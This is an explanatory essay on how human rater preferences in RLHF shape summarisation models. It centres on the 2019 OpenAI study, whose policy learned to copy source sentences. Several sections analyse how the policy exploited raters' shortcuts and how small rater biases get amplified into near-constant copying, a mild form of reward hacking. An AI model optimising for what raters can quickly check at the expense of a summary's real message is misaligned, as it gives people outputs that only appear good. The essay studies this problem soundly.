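# Why human raters of summaries may reward surface correctness over nuance

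## How rater choices train a summariser, and the 2019 model that learned to copy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. It suits tasks such as summarising, where people can recognise good work but nobody can write down a formula for it. Developers show people several summaries of one text, record which one each person prefers, and adjust the model to write more like the preferred ones. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried this at OpenAI on news articles and Reddit posts. The raters liked the results very much, but the researchers were less happy because the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source.

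Paid judges of summaries may pick copies because they reward what they can verify quickly, such as wording that matches the source, and overlook emphasis, tone and qualification, which take longer to judge. If so, a model trained on their choices will learn the same bias.

Developers still train models on judgements of this kind. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026 edition) describes how leading laboratories now combine RLHF with other training stages, including reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer. A program cannot check whether a summary has caught the point of an article the way it can check a sum, so training for that has to rely on someone's preference.

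A *rater* (also called a labeller or annotator) is the person who judges the summaries, though sometimes an AI model does this. A *preference label* is the record of a rater's choice.

### From a choice to a score

A rater reads the source text and a few candidate summaries, then picks the best. Ziegler and colleagues offered four candidates at a time, because a rater who has read the source can compare several summaries of it with little extra work. An earlier version of their system used scores from 1 to 10, but good raters often used the scale differently from one another, and scores drifted during training as raters adjusted to the changing summaries.

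A choice is easier to give consistently, but it records only which summary the rater preferred, not by how much or why. As Lambert points out, the chosen summary is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and every summary shown may be wrong.

Developers then fit a *reward model* to the choices. This is a language model whose final layer puts out a single number instead of a prediction of the next word. Training adjusts it until its scores predict what raters chose, by making the following loss as small as possible:

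$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{e^{r(x,y_0)}+e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}+e^{r(x,y_3)}}\right]$$

The source text is $x$, the four summaries are $y_0$ to $y_3$, and the rater chose $y_b$. $S$ is the set of all such records, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. The reward model's score for summary $y$ of text $x$ is $r(x,y)$. The fraction converts the four scores into the reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater would pick $y_b$. The loss for a record is zero if that estimate is 1, and it grows as the estimate falls.

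Ziegler and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign it needs if it is to be minimised. OpenAI's follow-up study, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), includes the sign in its version for two candidates, where the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores.

Suppose the reward model gives four summaries the scores 2, 1, 0 and 0. The formula converts these into probabilities of about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. If the rater picks the first summary, the loss is 0.49. If the rater picks the third, the loss is 2.49, and training raises the third summary's score and lowers the others. Over thousands of records, the reward model comes to give high scores to whatever the chosen summaries have in common.

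The rater contributes only the number $b$. One rater may have compared every summary's message with the source, and another may have picked the summary whose first line looked familiar. If they picked the same summary, they added identical rows to $S$.

### From a score to a policy

The model that writes the summaries is called the *policy*. It starts as a copy of an existing language model. During training, the policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring summaries more likely.

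Without a brake this goes badly. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to write cheerful prose with no brake on it, they got strings of repeated words that read as gibberish and scored almost perfectly. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score as the policy moves away from its starting point:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

$R$ is the reward the policy trains on. The policy writes summary $y$ for text $x$ with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, and the starting model would have written it with probability $\rho(y\mid x)$. When the two are equal, the logarithm is zero and there is no penalty. The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The logarithm's average over everything the policy writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution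 differs from another, so the deduction is called a *KL penalty*. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use one as of 2026.

Ziegler and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts. If training makes a summary a thousand times more likely than it was at the start, the deduction is about 0.69 for news and 0.21 for Reddit. For comparison, they had rescaled the reward model so that scores for the starting model's summaries averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

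The penalty keeps the policy writing English. It does much less to stop the policy from exaggerating what raters like. The policy that earns the highest possible average of $R$ has a known form, which Ziegler and colleagues state and Lambert derives:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x) \propto \rho(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The average of $R$ equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution on the right. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the average is highest when they do. The best policy therefore multiplies the starting model's probability for each summary by $e^{r/\beta}$. Because $\beta$ is small, even a modest difference in score changes the probabilities enormously.

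If the starting model would write a copied summary and a paraphrase equally often, and raters prefer the copy six times in ten, their fitted scores differ by the logarithm of 6/4, about 0.41. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal policy writes the copy $1.5^{10}$ times as often as the paraphrase, or roughly 58 times as often. These figures are only illustrative, because rescaling the scores changes the exponent and real training stops short of the optimum. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues still found a significant gap from the optimum after two million training samples. But a slight preference among raters can evidently lead a model to copy almost always, so a model's rate of copying is a poor measure of how strongly its raters favoured copies.

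### Surface correctness and nuance

Take this invented report from a local paper:

> The council may close Mill Lane library next spring. The building needs a new roof. But the repair will cost less than officers first feared, and most of the councillors who spoke on Tuesday wanted to keep the library open.

And two summaries of it:

> **Copied:** The council may close Mill Lane library next spring. The building needs a new roof.
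>
> **Rewritten:** The threatened Mill Lane library now looks likely to stay open because its roof will cost less to mend than feared and most councillors who spoke want to keep it.

Both sentences of the copied summary are in the source, so checking them one by one would find no errors. This agreement between a summary's individual statements and the source is *surface correctness*. But a reader who saw only this summary would expect the library to close, and the report suggests otherwise. The copied summary lacks *nuance*, which is what a summary conveys beyond its individual facts: emphasis, tone, degree of certainty, purpose and overall message.

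The rewritten summary has both properties, but they differ in how much time and attention a rater needs to judge them. A rater can check the copied version by finding two sentences in the source. But no single sentence settles whether "now looks likely to stay open" is right, so the rater has to read the whole report and decide whether the good news outweighs the bad.

Surface correctness and nuance overlap a little. A summary that changed "may close" to "will close" would lose nuance by misstating the degree of certainty, but a sentence-by-sentence check would still catch the error. The hard cases are like the copied summary above, where every sentence passes that check and the problem is what the summary leaves out.

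### Sixty thousand choices

Ziegler and colleagues started from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of the time. They used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Reddit posts from a collection called TL;DR (internet slang for "too long; didn't read"). Both sets came with *reference summaries* written by people, and on Reddit these were the posters themselves. The researchers cut each text to at most 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), added "TL;DR:" at the end as a prompt, and let the model write up to 75 more tokens. In the main runs the model never trained on the reference summaries, so everything it learned about summarising after its original training came through the raters.

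The raters were freelancers working through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Their written instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. They also had about a hundred examples that the researchers had judged. They made 60,000 four-way choices for the largest runs, whereas 5,000 had been enough when the same team trained GPT-2 on simpler stylistic tasks.

The researchers collected raters' choices throughout the policy's training, because a reward model trained only on the starting model's summaries may misjudge the different summaries the policy later produces. They kept sending raters the current policy's output and refitted the reward model 19 times. On about 65% of texts, raters preferred the resulting policy to one trained with all its labels collected at the start. But this method required labels within about half an hour, and quality control suffered.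 By the time Scale identified a poor rater, the reward model could already have been trained on some of that rater's choices.

The design implies another consequence of collecting labels this way, which the researchers do not discuss. Once a policy copies nearly all the time, the four summaries a rater compares are nearly all copies. The rater's choice then shows which passage to copy, but not whether to copy at all.

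For comparison, the researchers also tested GPT-2 with no further training (the *zero-shot* model), a *supervised* model trained to imitate the reference summaries, and a combined model that had supervised training first and then trained on raters' choices. They also included *lead-3*, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the source. For each comparison, they drew 1,024 texts from each collection and had three raters judge the summaries of each text. The summary that most raters preferred won.

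The table below gives the share of sentences each summariser copied whole, the number of its summaries the researchers found accurate in a sample of 30 texts per collection, and the share of texts on which raters preferred the main policy to that summariser. Each cell gives the Reddit figure first and the news figure second.

| Summariser | Sentences copied | Accurate, of 30 | Main policy preferred |
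|---|---|---|---|
| Main policy (raters' choices only) | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 | – |
| Zero-shot | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 | 96% / 91% |
| Supervised | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 | 97% / 80% |
| Supervised, then raters' choices | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 | 80% / 74% |
| Reference summaries | 1% / 3% | no count | 96% / 84% |
| Lead-3 | all | no count | 45% / 40% |

The accuracy column is the best argument for the copying policy. Ziegler and colleagues counted a summary as accurate if it made only statements that the source supports, which is almost exactly surface correctness. The sample was only thirty texts, but the gap between 26 and 11 accurate summaries on Reddit is too wide to put down to luck. The models that paraphrased did so badly, swapping names or combining several source sentences into a false statement. A rater who wanted a true summary from these models was right to choose the copy.

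The results in the bottom two rows are stranger. On Reddit, the human-written references lost to the main policy on 96% of texts, as often as the zero-shot model did, though that model's summaries were accurate only a fifth of the time. On news, the references did slightly worse than the supervised model, which got about a third of its summaries wrong. If the references were accurate, raters gave them little credit for it.

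Lead-3, which always copies the top of the page, beat the trained policy by 55 to 45 on Reddit and 60 to 40 on news, even though the policy copied more selectively. The policy copied the first three words of 28% of Reddit posts, but only 0.2% of posts that began with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "okay". On news the figures were 78% overall and 1.4% for articles that opened with a label and a colon. The researchers could not attribute this selectivity to the raters' choices, since the zero-shot model also skipped such openings. With 1,024 texts the margin of sampling error is about three percentage points, so lead-3's advantage is probably not due to which texts were sampled. It could still be due to chance in the training run, because runs varied a good deal, and the Reddit policy trained on 60,000 labels lost to the one trained on 30,000 on 60% of texts.

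ROUGE, an automatic measure, scores a summary by the words and word sequences it shares with the reference summary. The main policy scored lower than the supervised model on both collections, although raters preferred it on 97% and 80% of texts. ROUGE scores can't be used to decide which ranking is right, because using them this way assumes the raters were wrong not to treat the reference as the model to imitate.

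### What the copies left out

Ziegler and colleagues print the summaries of three randomly drawn Reddit posts, which give a better feel for the trade-off than the percentages do.

In one post, the writer argues that nobody yet knows why some voting machines showed odd totals in an election, and makes up an example to show how the discrepancy could be harmless. In the example, a machine logs 120 votes but the board is told of only 100, because the other 20 are ballots that needed scanning twice. The reference summary gives the writer's point, that there are no grounds for saying the problem favours either candidate. The trained policy copied the made-up example word for word, except that it dropped the introductory "E.g." and cut the end. A reader of the summary would mistake the hypothetical for a report of what happened.

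Another writer enjoyed the early seasons of a television series but found the last one dreadful. The reference summary goes through the seasons and covers both opinions, while the copied summary mentions only the writer's enjoyment.

The third post is a long, heartfelt tribute to a musician. The poster's own reference summary reads, in full, "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A rater could prefer several copied sentences to that without being lazy.

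Three samples cannot establish a rate, and there is no record of how raters judged them. But they show that a copy can pass every sentence-level check while losing the message, and that human-written summaries on Reddit were not always good. In all three cases the copy is also much longer than the reference, which may have helped it with raters. Stiennon and colleagues later found that length accounted for about five percentage points of raters' preference for the team's models over the references.

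### Two readings of the copying

Ziegler and colleagues offer two interpretations of their result. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not told them to penalise copying. The starting model sometimes copied, and was accurate when it did, so training would have reinforced copying even if the raters made no mistakes. The resulting model "degenerated to copying", but its summaries were at least accurate.

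The researchers did not think accuracy fully explained why raters preferred copied summaries to human references, because a reference can be accurate too. Their other interpretation is that raters worked faster by mainly checking for copying, which is very easy to see, and that the live system's hurried quality control failed to catch them. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the blog post that went with the paper, says more bluntly that raters wanted to work as quickly as possible and followed the rule "if the summary copies, then select it".

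The blog post, unlike the paper, also includes the researchers' own opinion of the references. They found the references accurate and thought that they "better capture the overall message". In the terms above, the researchers were claiming that the references matched the copies in surface correctness and beat them in nuance, and that raters had missed the difference.

Much depends on that verdict, but the evidence for it is thin. The accuracy check covered four models and left out the references, so there is no count of how many references were accurate. The design may also have put the references at a disadvantage. The researchers cut every text to 500 tokens, while the references summarise whole articles and posts. A reference could therefore mention something true from beyond the cut, which would look like an invention to a rater who saw only the shortened text. How often this happened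 is unknown.

The evidence from OpenAI's later work is mixed. Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2019 study, again found that raters preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries of news articles. This time the researchers checked the ratings by hand and generally agreed with them, which considerably weakens the 2019 complaint for news. News articles tend to put the main facts first, so the first three sentences often make a decent summary.

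In the later study, simple copying baselines did poorly with raters on Reddit posts, whereas the 2019 raters had preferred lead-3 to the references on 97% of texts. Stiennon and colleagues had changed two things that could each explain the reversal. They trained and supervised their raters far more closely, and they kept only posts whose references were between 24 and 48 tokens long, which would have removed the seven-word joke about Emma. The 2019 raters may have been careless, or they may have had worse references to choose from, and we can't separate these explanations by comparing the two studies.

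Rerunning the original experiment would be difficult. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes a reconstruction of OpenAI's code that matched the original results only on the style tasks. The engineers also found that part of the original data had been corrupted or lost.

The larger gap in the evidence is that neither the paper nor the blog post contains timing data, although the shortcut explanation is about how raters spent their time. The researchers inferred how raters chose from what they chose. They were somewhat unsure of this inference, writing in the paper's abstract that the model "may be exploiting" simple heuristics and in the blog post that it was "likely exploiting" them. The inference is reasonable, but a rater who read every word and sincerely preferred the safest summary would have produced the same labels.

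That leaves three explanations for why raters' choices might favour surface correctness over nuance. Raters may be saving effort by checking only what is easy to check. Or they may try to judge nuance but disagree about it, as the researchers often disagreed with one another about the best of four summaries. In that case, their differences over nuance would largely cancel out over thousands of labels, leaving mostly their shared judgements about plain facts. Or they may have done what OpenAI asked and punished inaccuracy, at a time when the model's paraphrases were usually wrong and a copy was often the best summary available.

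## The view that raters save effort by checking what is cheap to check

Suppose a rater earns $0.20 for each comparison. Checking which summary copies the source takes 20 seconds, so a rater who does nothing else gets through 180 comparisons an hour and earns $36. Reading the whole source and weighing each summary against it takes 90 seconds, so a rater who does this gets through 40 comparisons an hour and earns $8.

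The numbers are invented, but the ratio between the two wages doesn't depend on the pay per comparison. At $0.40 a comparison, the quick rater earns $72 an hour and the careful one $16. The careful rater earns more than before, but would also gain more by hurrying.

An employer could refuse to pay for careless labels, but would have to spot them first. When one summary is gibberish or gets a name wrong, both raters will reject it. Their labels differ when a summary copies the source accurately but misses the point, as with the Mill Lane library, and in those cases the employer usually has no correct answer to check the labels against. To bring the quick rater's earnings down to $8 an hour, the employer would have to reject 78% of that rater's labels.

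A rater who takes this shortcut isn't necessarily cheating. In the 2019 experiment, choosing summaries copied from the source text was a fast way to meet the instructions' requirement for accuracy. OpenAI suspected that its raters took this shortcut, but did not report their pay in its blog post, so the real incentive may have been much weaker or stronger than in the example.

### Paying for one task when the job has two

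Employers in many trades have the same problem, which Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled mathematically in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In economics, a *principal* pays for work and an *agent* does it. The paper opens with the example of a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure. The usual models of the time included only one kind of effort, so they could represent only the supporters' argument.

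A version with two kinds of effort, simpler than Holmstrom and Milgrom's own, shows how the bonus does its damage. Let $f$ be the effort a rater puts into checking facts and $t$ the effort put into judging tone. The employer pays a fixed wage $w$ plus a bonus of $b$ for each unit of $f$. The employer can't observe $t$ and pays nothing for it, but the rater cares about getting the tone right, and this is worth $m$ per unit. The rater's payoff is

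$$U = w + bf + mt - \tfrac{1}{2}(f^2 + t^2) - kft$$

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort more tiring than the last. The constant $k$, between 0 and 1, makes effort on either task more tiring when the rater is working hard on the other, because both draw on the same time and concentration.

The rater increases each kind of effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. Setting the two derivatives of $U$ to zero gives

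$$b = f + kt, \qquad m = t + kf$$

The second equation gives $t = m - kf$. Putting that into the first and solving for $f$, then doing the same for $t$, gives

$$f = \frac{b - km}{1 - k^2}, \qquad t = \frac{m - kb}{1 - k^2}$$

The bonus $b$ has a minus sign in the formula for tone. With $k = 0.5$ and $m = 1$, the efforts are as follows.

| Bonus for facts, $b$ | Effort on facts, $f$ | Effort on tone, $t$ |
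|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

The rater cares about tone equally in the top and bottom rows, but the bonus means they would give up too much pay by spending an hour on tone instead of fact-checking. An employer who measures only fact-checking would see it triple and conclude that the scheme was a success.

Pay per comparison encourages fact-checking only indirectly. It rewards finishing, and a rater in a hurry can still match a summary's sentences to the source. The incentive is more direct when an employer mixes in gold questions (test items with known answers) and drops raters who fail them, because it is easier to write a known answer for a wrong name than for a wrong emphasis.

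### When a flat wage does better

Holmstrom and Milgrom also ask how large a bonus the employer should offer. Write $B_f$ and $B_t$ for what one more unit of each effort is worth to the employer. In the small version above, as long as the rater puts some effort into both tasks, their answer becomes

$$b^{*} = \frac{B_f - kB_t}{1 + r\sigma^2(1 - k^2)}$$

Here $r$ is the rater's dislike of risk and $\sigma^2$ is the random error in measuring fact-checking. The denominator shrinks the bonus when the measurement is poor, because a noisy bonus depends partly on luck, and raters want compensation for that risk. The numerator matters more for summaries. Each extra unit of fact-checking that the bonus produces takes away $k$ units of effort on tone, so the employer has to subtract the value of that lost effort. With $k$ at 0.5, the best bonus falls to zero once judging tone is worth twice as much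 to the employer as checking facts, even if the employer can measure fact-checking perfectly.

They get a starker result by assuming that only the total amount of work tires the agent, however it is divided. In their example, a homeowner can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless without some attention to detail, and that the contractor doesn't mind doing a certain amount of work. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then leads the contractor to put all their effort into punctuality. With a fixed wage, the contractor has no reason to favour either task and will divide the time as the homeowner asks. The fixed wage is therefore best, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

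The assumption that people will work without a bonus is a strong one for raters. The rater in the table does no fact-checking if $b$ is 0.5 or below, because only the pay makes it worthwhile. If the rater also cared about facts with a weight of 1, a flat wage would produce 0.67 units of each effort, the same as the top row. An employer who moves indifferent raters to a flat wage may get less work.

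It is also unclear whether facts and tone compete for effort, since reading an article to the end helps with both. If checking facts made tone easier to judge, $k$ would be negative and the bonus would help. At $k = -0.5$, raising $b$ from 1 to 1.5 lifts effort on tone from 2 to 2.33. That may describe a rater who verifies a paraphrase by reading the whole source, but not one who finds a copied sentence in the source and stops there, which is the behaviour the effort-saving explanation is about.

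Holmstrom and Milgrom also propose dividing the job. The employer gives the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another, with weak ones. One rater would earn a bonus for checking a summary's facts, and another would earn a wage for judging its message. Both would have to read the source, so the employer would pay for some of the reading twice.

### Hourly wages that work like piece rates

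Many raters are paid by the hour, but a time limit can still give them a reason to hurry. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, draws on a 2025 survey of 160 American data workers and interviews with 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour. About seven in ten had an "average estimated time" to meet on each task, and more than half of those workers felt the times were often too short for accurate work. A third of them skipped tasks or passed them on every week for that reason.

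One interviewee, who worked for Telus, a company that supplies raters to Google, described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours. Someone who took ten minutes would still earn only five minutes' pay. At the survey's median wage of $15 an hour, that is $1.25 for ten minutes' work, or $7.50 an hour. A former worker on the platform Outlier had five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some Outlier projects, a task expired at its maximum time and the worker earned nothing for it.

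A cap of this kind puts less pressure on raters than the piece rate in the opening example, because it gives them no reason to finish in 20 seconds. But they must choose which checks to fit in, and the obvious ones to start with are those that quickly give a definite answer.

The survey's findings on penalties also support this view. Of the workers surveyed, 31% had been suspended, nearly always without pay, and only 14% thought their employer had made the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. A rater in that position has good reason to prefer a judgement they can defend by pointing to a sentence in the source. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that in late 2024 Google stopped encouraging raters to skip specialised material they lacked the expertise to judge, and instead encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. This made partial checking an official part of the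 job.

The survey is weak evidence of how common these conditions are. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to respond. The respondents' jobs also varied, from rating search results to writing content. But complaints about time go back further. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites a 2023 Bloomberg report that people assessing answers from Google's Bard chatbot sometimes had as little as three minutes for each.

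Pay varies widely. Google's "super raters", whose work is among the closest to judging summaries, reviewed and rewrote AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* puts their pay at $28 to $32 an hour at first, before the contractor GlobalLogic brought in new workers at $18 to $22. Bitter (2026), in *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours*, reported high pay but chaotic scheduling at Uber's AI-training business. The median of 3,262 rates advertised on one commercial job board was $50 an hour in December 2026 (AITraining.jobs, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026). Advertised rates can overstate earnings. Two thirds of the workers in the 2025 survey spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time.

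These figures don't show whether raters have a reason to rush. In the model, that depends on how much a rater loses by spending another minute on a task, and a rater earning $50 an hour under a strict time limit may lose more than one earning $15 an hour with no limit.

### Settling for an answer that will do

Careful thought takes effort, even for raters who earn a flat wage and have no time limit. Survey researchers have found that when a question is hard to answer well, some people settle for an adequate answer, which the researchers call *satisficing*. In the milder form, respondents consider only some of what they know, or weigh it carelessly. In the stronger form, they don't consult what they know at all and give something that only looks like an answer, such as agreeing with any statement they are shown or giving every item on a list the same score.

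A rater might satisfice by accepting the first accurate summary without ever considering what it emphasizes. Unlike in the bonus model, a rater could do this on a fixed wage, with no time limit and no intention of skipping any of the work.

Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) suggest in their course for survey researchers, *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, that labelling may be even more prone to such problems than surveys are, because it is so repetitive. The course includes an experiment that compared five designs of the same labelling task. Depending on the design, people labelled 52% to 59% of items as offensive language and 27% to 34% as hate speech. Task design can therefore change the labels, but the experiment doesn't demonstrate satisficing, because a new design may also change how people understand the question.

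In the clearest recent cases of raters saving effort, they used AI to do the work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several of the many thousands of contractors who help improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for this. The work included evaluation tasks, and the internal rules forbid even the writing aid Grammarly, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). A few dismissals can't show how widespread the practice is, but when a contractor uses a chatbot for a comparison task, the preference label may record the chatbot's choice instead of the rater's.

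Eckman and colleagues advise anyone collecting labels to record the time spent on each item and any changes of mind, but there are no such records from the 2019 experiment.

### What raters read before they choose

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) provides the most direct look at how raters read. De Langis, Walker and colleagues recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for online research, and had them compare 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses (not summaries), with three raters for each pair. Each screen showed a prompt and two responses, and raters chose the more helpful one.

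All the text was blurred, and moving the mouse over a word revealed it. The software tracked the cursor, and the researchers counted a word as read if the cursor stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. Nobody reads every word by this measure, since people pass quickly over words like "the". Earlier work had found that mouse tracking gives results similar to eye tracking, but reading this way is unnatural, and some pilot participants complained that it slowed them down.

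Participants received $3 for completing a tutorial and ten pairs, so they earned more per hour if they finished sooner. They spent about a third of a second per word on the responses. At that pace, reading all 350 or so words on an average screen would take nearly two minutes. A participant who read ten such screens in full would earn between $9 and $10 an hour, and less once the tutorial is included.

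The raters read selectively, covering on average 55% of the words in the responses and 59% of those in the prompts. They rarely skipped words near the beginning of a response but skipped more as it went on. They also skipped more words in the response they rejected (about 22) than in the one they chose (about 16), although the rejected responses were slightly shorter on average. De Langis and colleagues conclude that raters often make up their minds before they finish reading, and call this "cognitive economy".

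Raters went back to something they had already read in 54% of trials. They returned to the response they eventually chose in 38% of trials, to the rejected one in 25%, and to the prompt in 26%. Of those who went back to anything, 74% finished on the response they chose. This looks more like confirming a choice than reconsidering it.

These raters showed no bias toward the response that came first. This counts against the simplest form of satisficing, in which raters take the first acceptable option and so should favour the first response.

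It is hard to know how much of this applies to summaries. In the chatbot study, the prompt averaged 84 words and the two responses together about 270. In a summary task the source is longer than the summaries, so a rater saves the most time by skimming the source, but de Langis and colleagues found that raters mostly skipped text in the responses. Their data also can't separate attention to facts from attention to tone. The data show that paid raters skip some of the text, but it is an inference that nuance suffers most as a result.

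If raters read the start of a source more thoroughly than the end, a summary copied from the top has an advantage, because it matches the part they are most likely to have read. This may partly explain why the 2019 raters preferred lead-3 to the trained policy.

### Is skipping careless or sensible?

Skipping text may be a good use of a rater's time. If one response has gone badly wrong by its second sentence and the other is fine, the rater has little reason to finish the bad one. De Langis and colleagues note that low coverage can be a sign of either careless reading or an easy choice. Raters skipped more of the responses they rejected, which fits an easy choice. So does the finding that raters who agreed with each other had covered 58% of the words and raters who disagreed had covered 57%, a difference well within chance. If skimming produced bad labels, we would expect skimmers to disagree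 more.

This is a good objection to treating every skipped word as a fault. But it uses agreement to test quality, and agreement is a poor test for this mistake. Two raters who both stop before the last sentence will both miss what is in it, and will agree. The mouse-tracking data also give reason to doubt that agreement shows care. Raters who disagreed had read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word against 315) and had gone back and forth between the two responses more often. This is probably because some pairs were harder, which caused both the slow reading and the disagreement. Agreement on the easy pairs would then hide any harm that skimming does on the hard ones.

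The part that raters skip can determine which summary is better. In the Mill Lane library report, the good news comes last. A rater who stopped after two sentences would think the copied summary was complete and the rewritten one was made up, and so would reject the better summary as inaccurate. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that raters may overlook relevant information in this way, and suggest asking them comprehension questions about the later part of each response.

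Whether it makes sense to stop reading also depends on who pays for the extra time. Suppose the unread text would take 30 seconds to read and has a one-in-twenty chance of changing the rater's choice. At $15 an hour, that time is worth 12.5 cents, so each corrected label costs an average of $2.50 in reading time. A rater paid per label bears that whole cost and gets nothing for the correction, so it makes sense for the rater to stop, however much the correction is worth to the developer.

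The developer could instead spend the $2.50 on a dozen more labels at $0.20 each. That would often be the better purchase if raters' mistakes were random, because random mistakes tend to cancel out. But raters who all stop reading at the same place make the same mistake, and more of their labels only reinforce it in the reward model.

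## The view that honest raters cannot agree about nuance

Raters who have no deadline and earn a good hourly wage may still disagree about which summary is best. Ziegler and colleagues thought this was partly because of the task itself. A rater may be quite sure whether a summary is accurate, whether it is grammatical and whether it covers the important points. But the rater usually has to choose among summaries that each fail in some way, and decide whether, say, a missing point matters more than a wrong name. Ziegler and colleagues found it hard to do this consistently themselves.

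On this view, raters agree about facts but disagree about emphasis and tone, so averaging their ratings can lose nuance even when no rater is lazy.

### What averaging removes

Suppose 90% of raters reject a summary with a wrong name, but only 55% prefer one emphasis to another. A reward model that fits these choices exactly will give the first pair scores that differ by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and the second pair scores that differ by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The name then counts eleven times as much as the emphasis, even if every rater thought hard about both.

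When two summaries are equally accurate, a gap of 0.2 due to emphasis is still enough to decide between them. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value used for news in 2019, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the more popular emphasis by about seven. Nuance would disappear altogether only if raters split almost evenly on emphasis.

Different priorities alone wouldn't produce an even split. Raters might all see that the rewritten library summary has the better message and differ only in how many factual errors they would forgive for it. Given two equally accurate summaries, they would then all choose the one with the better message, and the reward model would learn to score better messages higher. Their ratings would cancel out only if they disagreed about which message is better.

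*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, sorts its causes into the data, the task and the annotators, and distinguishes systematic from random variation. The distinction matters because a habit that most raters share, such as stopping at the same place in a text, doesn't average out.

### A shared rule in 2019?

To check the quality of their labels, Ziegler and colleagues had two of the researchers judge 100 comparisons that five raters had each already judged. They did this for Reddit summaries and for a simpler task, choosing the most positive continuation of a passage of fiction. Each comparison offered four texts, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time.

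| Who is compared | Positive continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |
| Two raters | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| A researcher and a rater | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |

The researchers disagreed with each other on about four comparisons in ten, which is good evidence that the task was hard for people who were trying. But in the Reddit column, raters agreed with one another more often than they agreed with the researchers. If raters were just less reliable judges of the same thing, we would expect the opposite.

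A little algebra makes this precise. Suppose that each comparison has one best answer. A rater picks it with probability $\tfrac14 + u$ and a researcher with probability $\tfrac14 + v$, and anyone who misses it picks one of the other three at random. The chance that a rater and a researcher agree is then

$$P = \tfrac14 + \tfrac43\,uv$$

The term $uv$ becomes $u^2$ for two raters and $v^2$ for two researchers. The rater–researcher rate should therefore exceed 25% by the geometric mean of the amounts by which the other two rates exceed it. For positive continuations, those amounts are 13 and 37 points. Their geometric mean is 22, so the formula predicts 47%, and the observed 44% is well within the error. For Reddit summaries, the amounts are 21 and 36 points, and the formula predicts about 52%, but the observed rate is only 38%.

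On summaries, the raters seem to have shared something that the researchers did not. It could have been a shortcut, such as choosing the summary that contained a copied sentence. All the summaries in this check came from the starting model, which copied only 4% of its sentences on Reddit. If each summary had two sentences, about 28% of the sets of four would contain a copied sentence. Raters who always chose that summary, and guessed at random when there wasn't one, would agree 46% of the time. The exact match with the table is luck, but the calculation shows that a rule can produce this much agreement even when it seldom applies.

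Other habits, such as preferring longer summaries, would fit equally well, and so would a sincere idea of a good summary that differed from the researchers'. Scale's quality control may also have selected for a common standard. Scale gave the task to a small group of trusted raters, kept the comparisons on which several of them agreed, and used these as gold questions to filter out freelancers who chose differently. Scale therefore didn't test freelancers on comparisons that divided the trusted group, which may have included close calls about emphasis.

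The numbers are also imprecise, since an error of ±5 points is about one standard error for 100 comparisons. The direct gap between 46% and 38% is only about one and a half standard errors, and a gap that large would occur by chance roughly one time in seven. The shortfall from the predicted 52% is stronger evidence, at about two and a half standard errors, but the prediction is an upper limit, and agreement can fall below it merely because raters and researchers find different comparisons easy.

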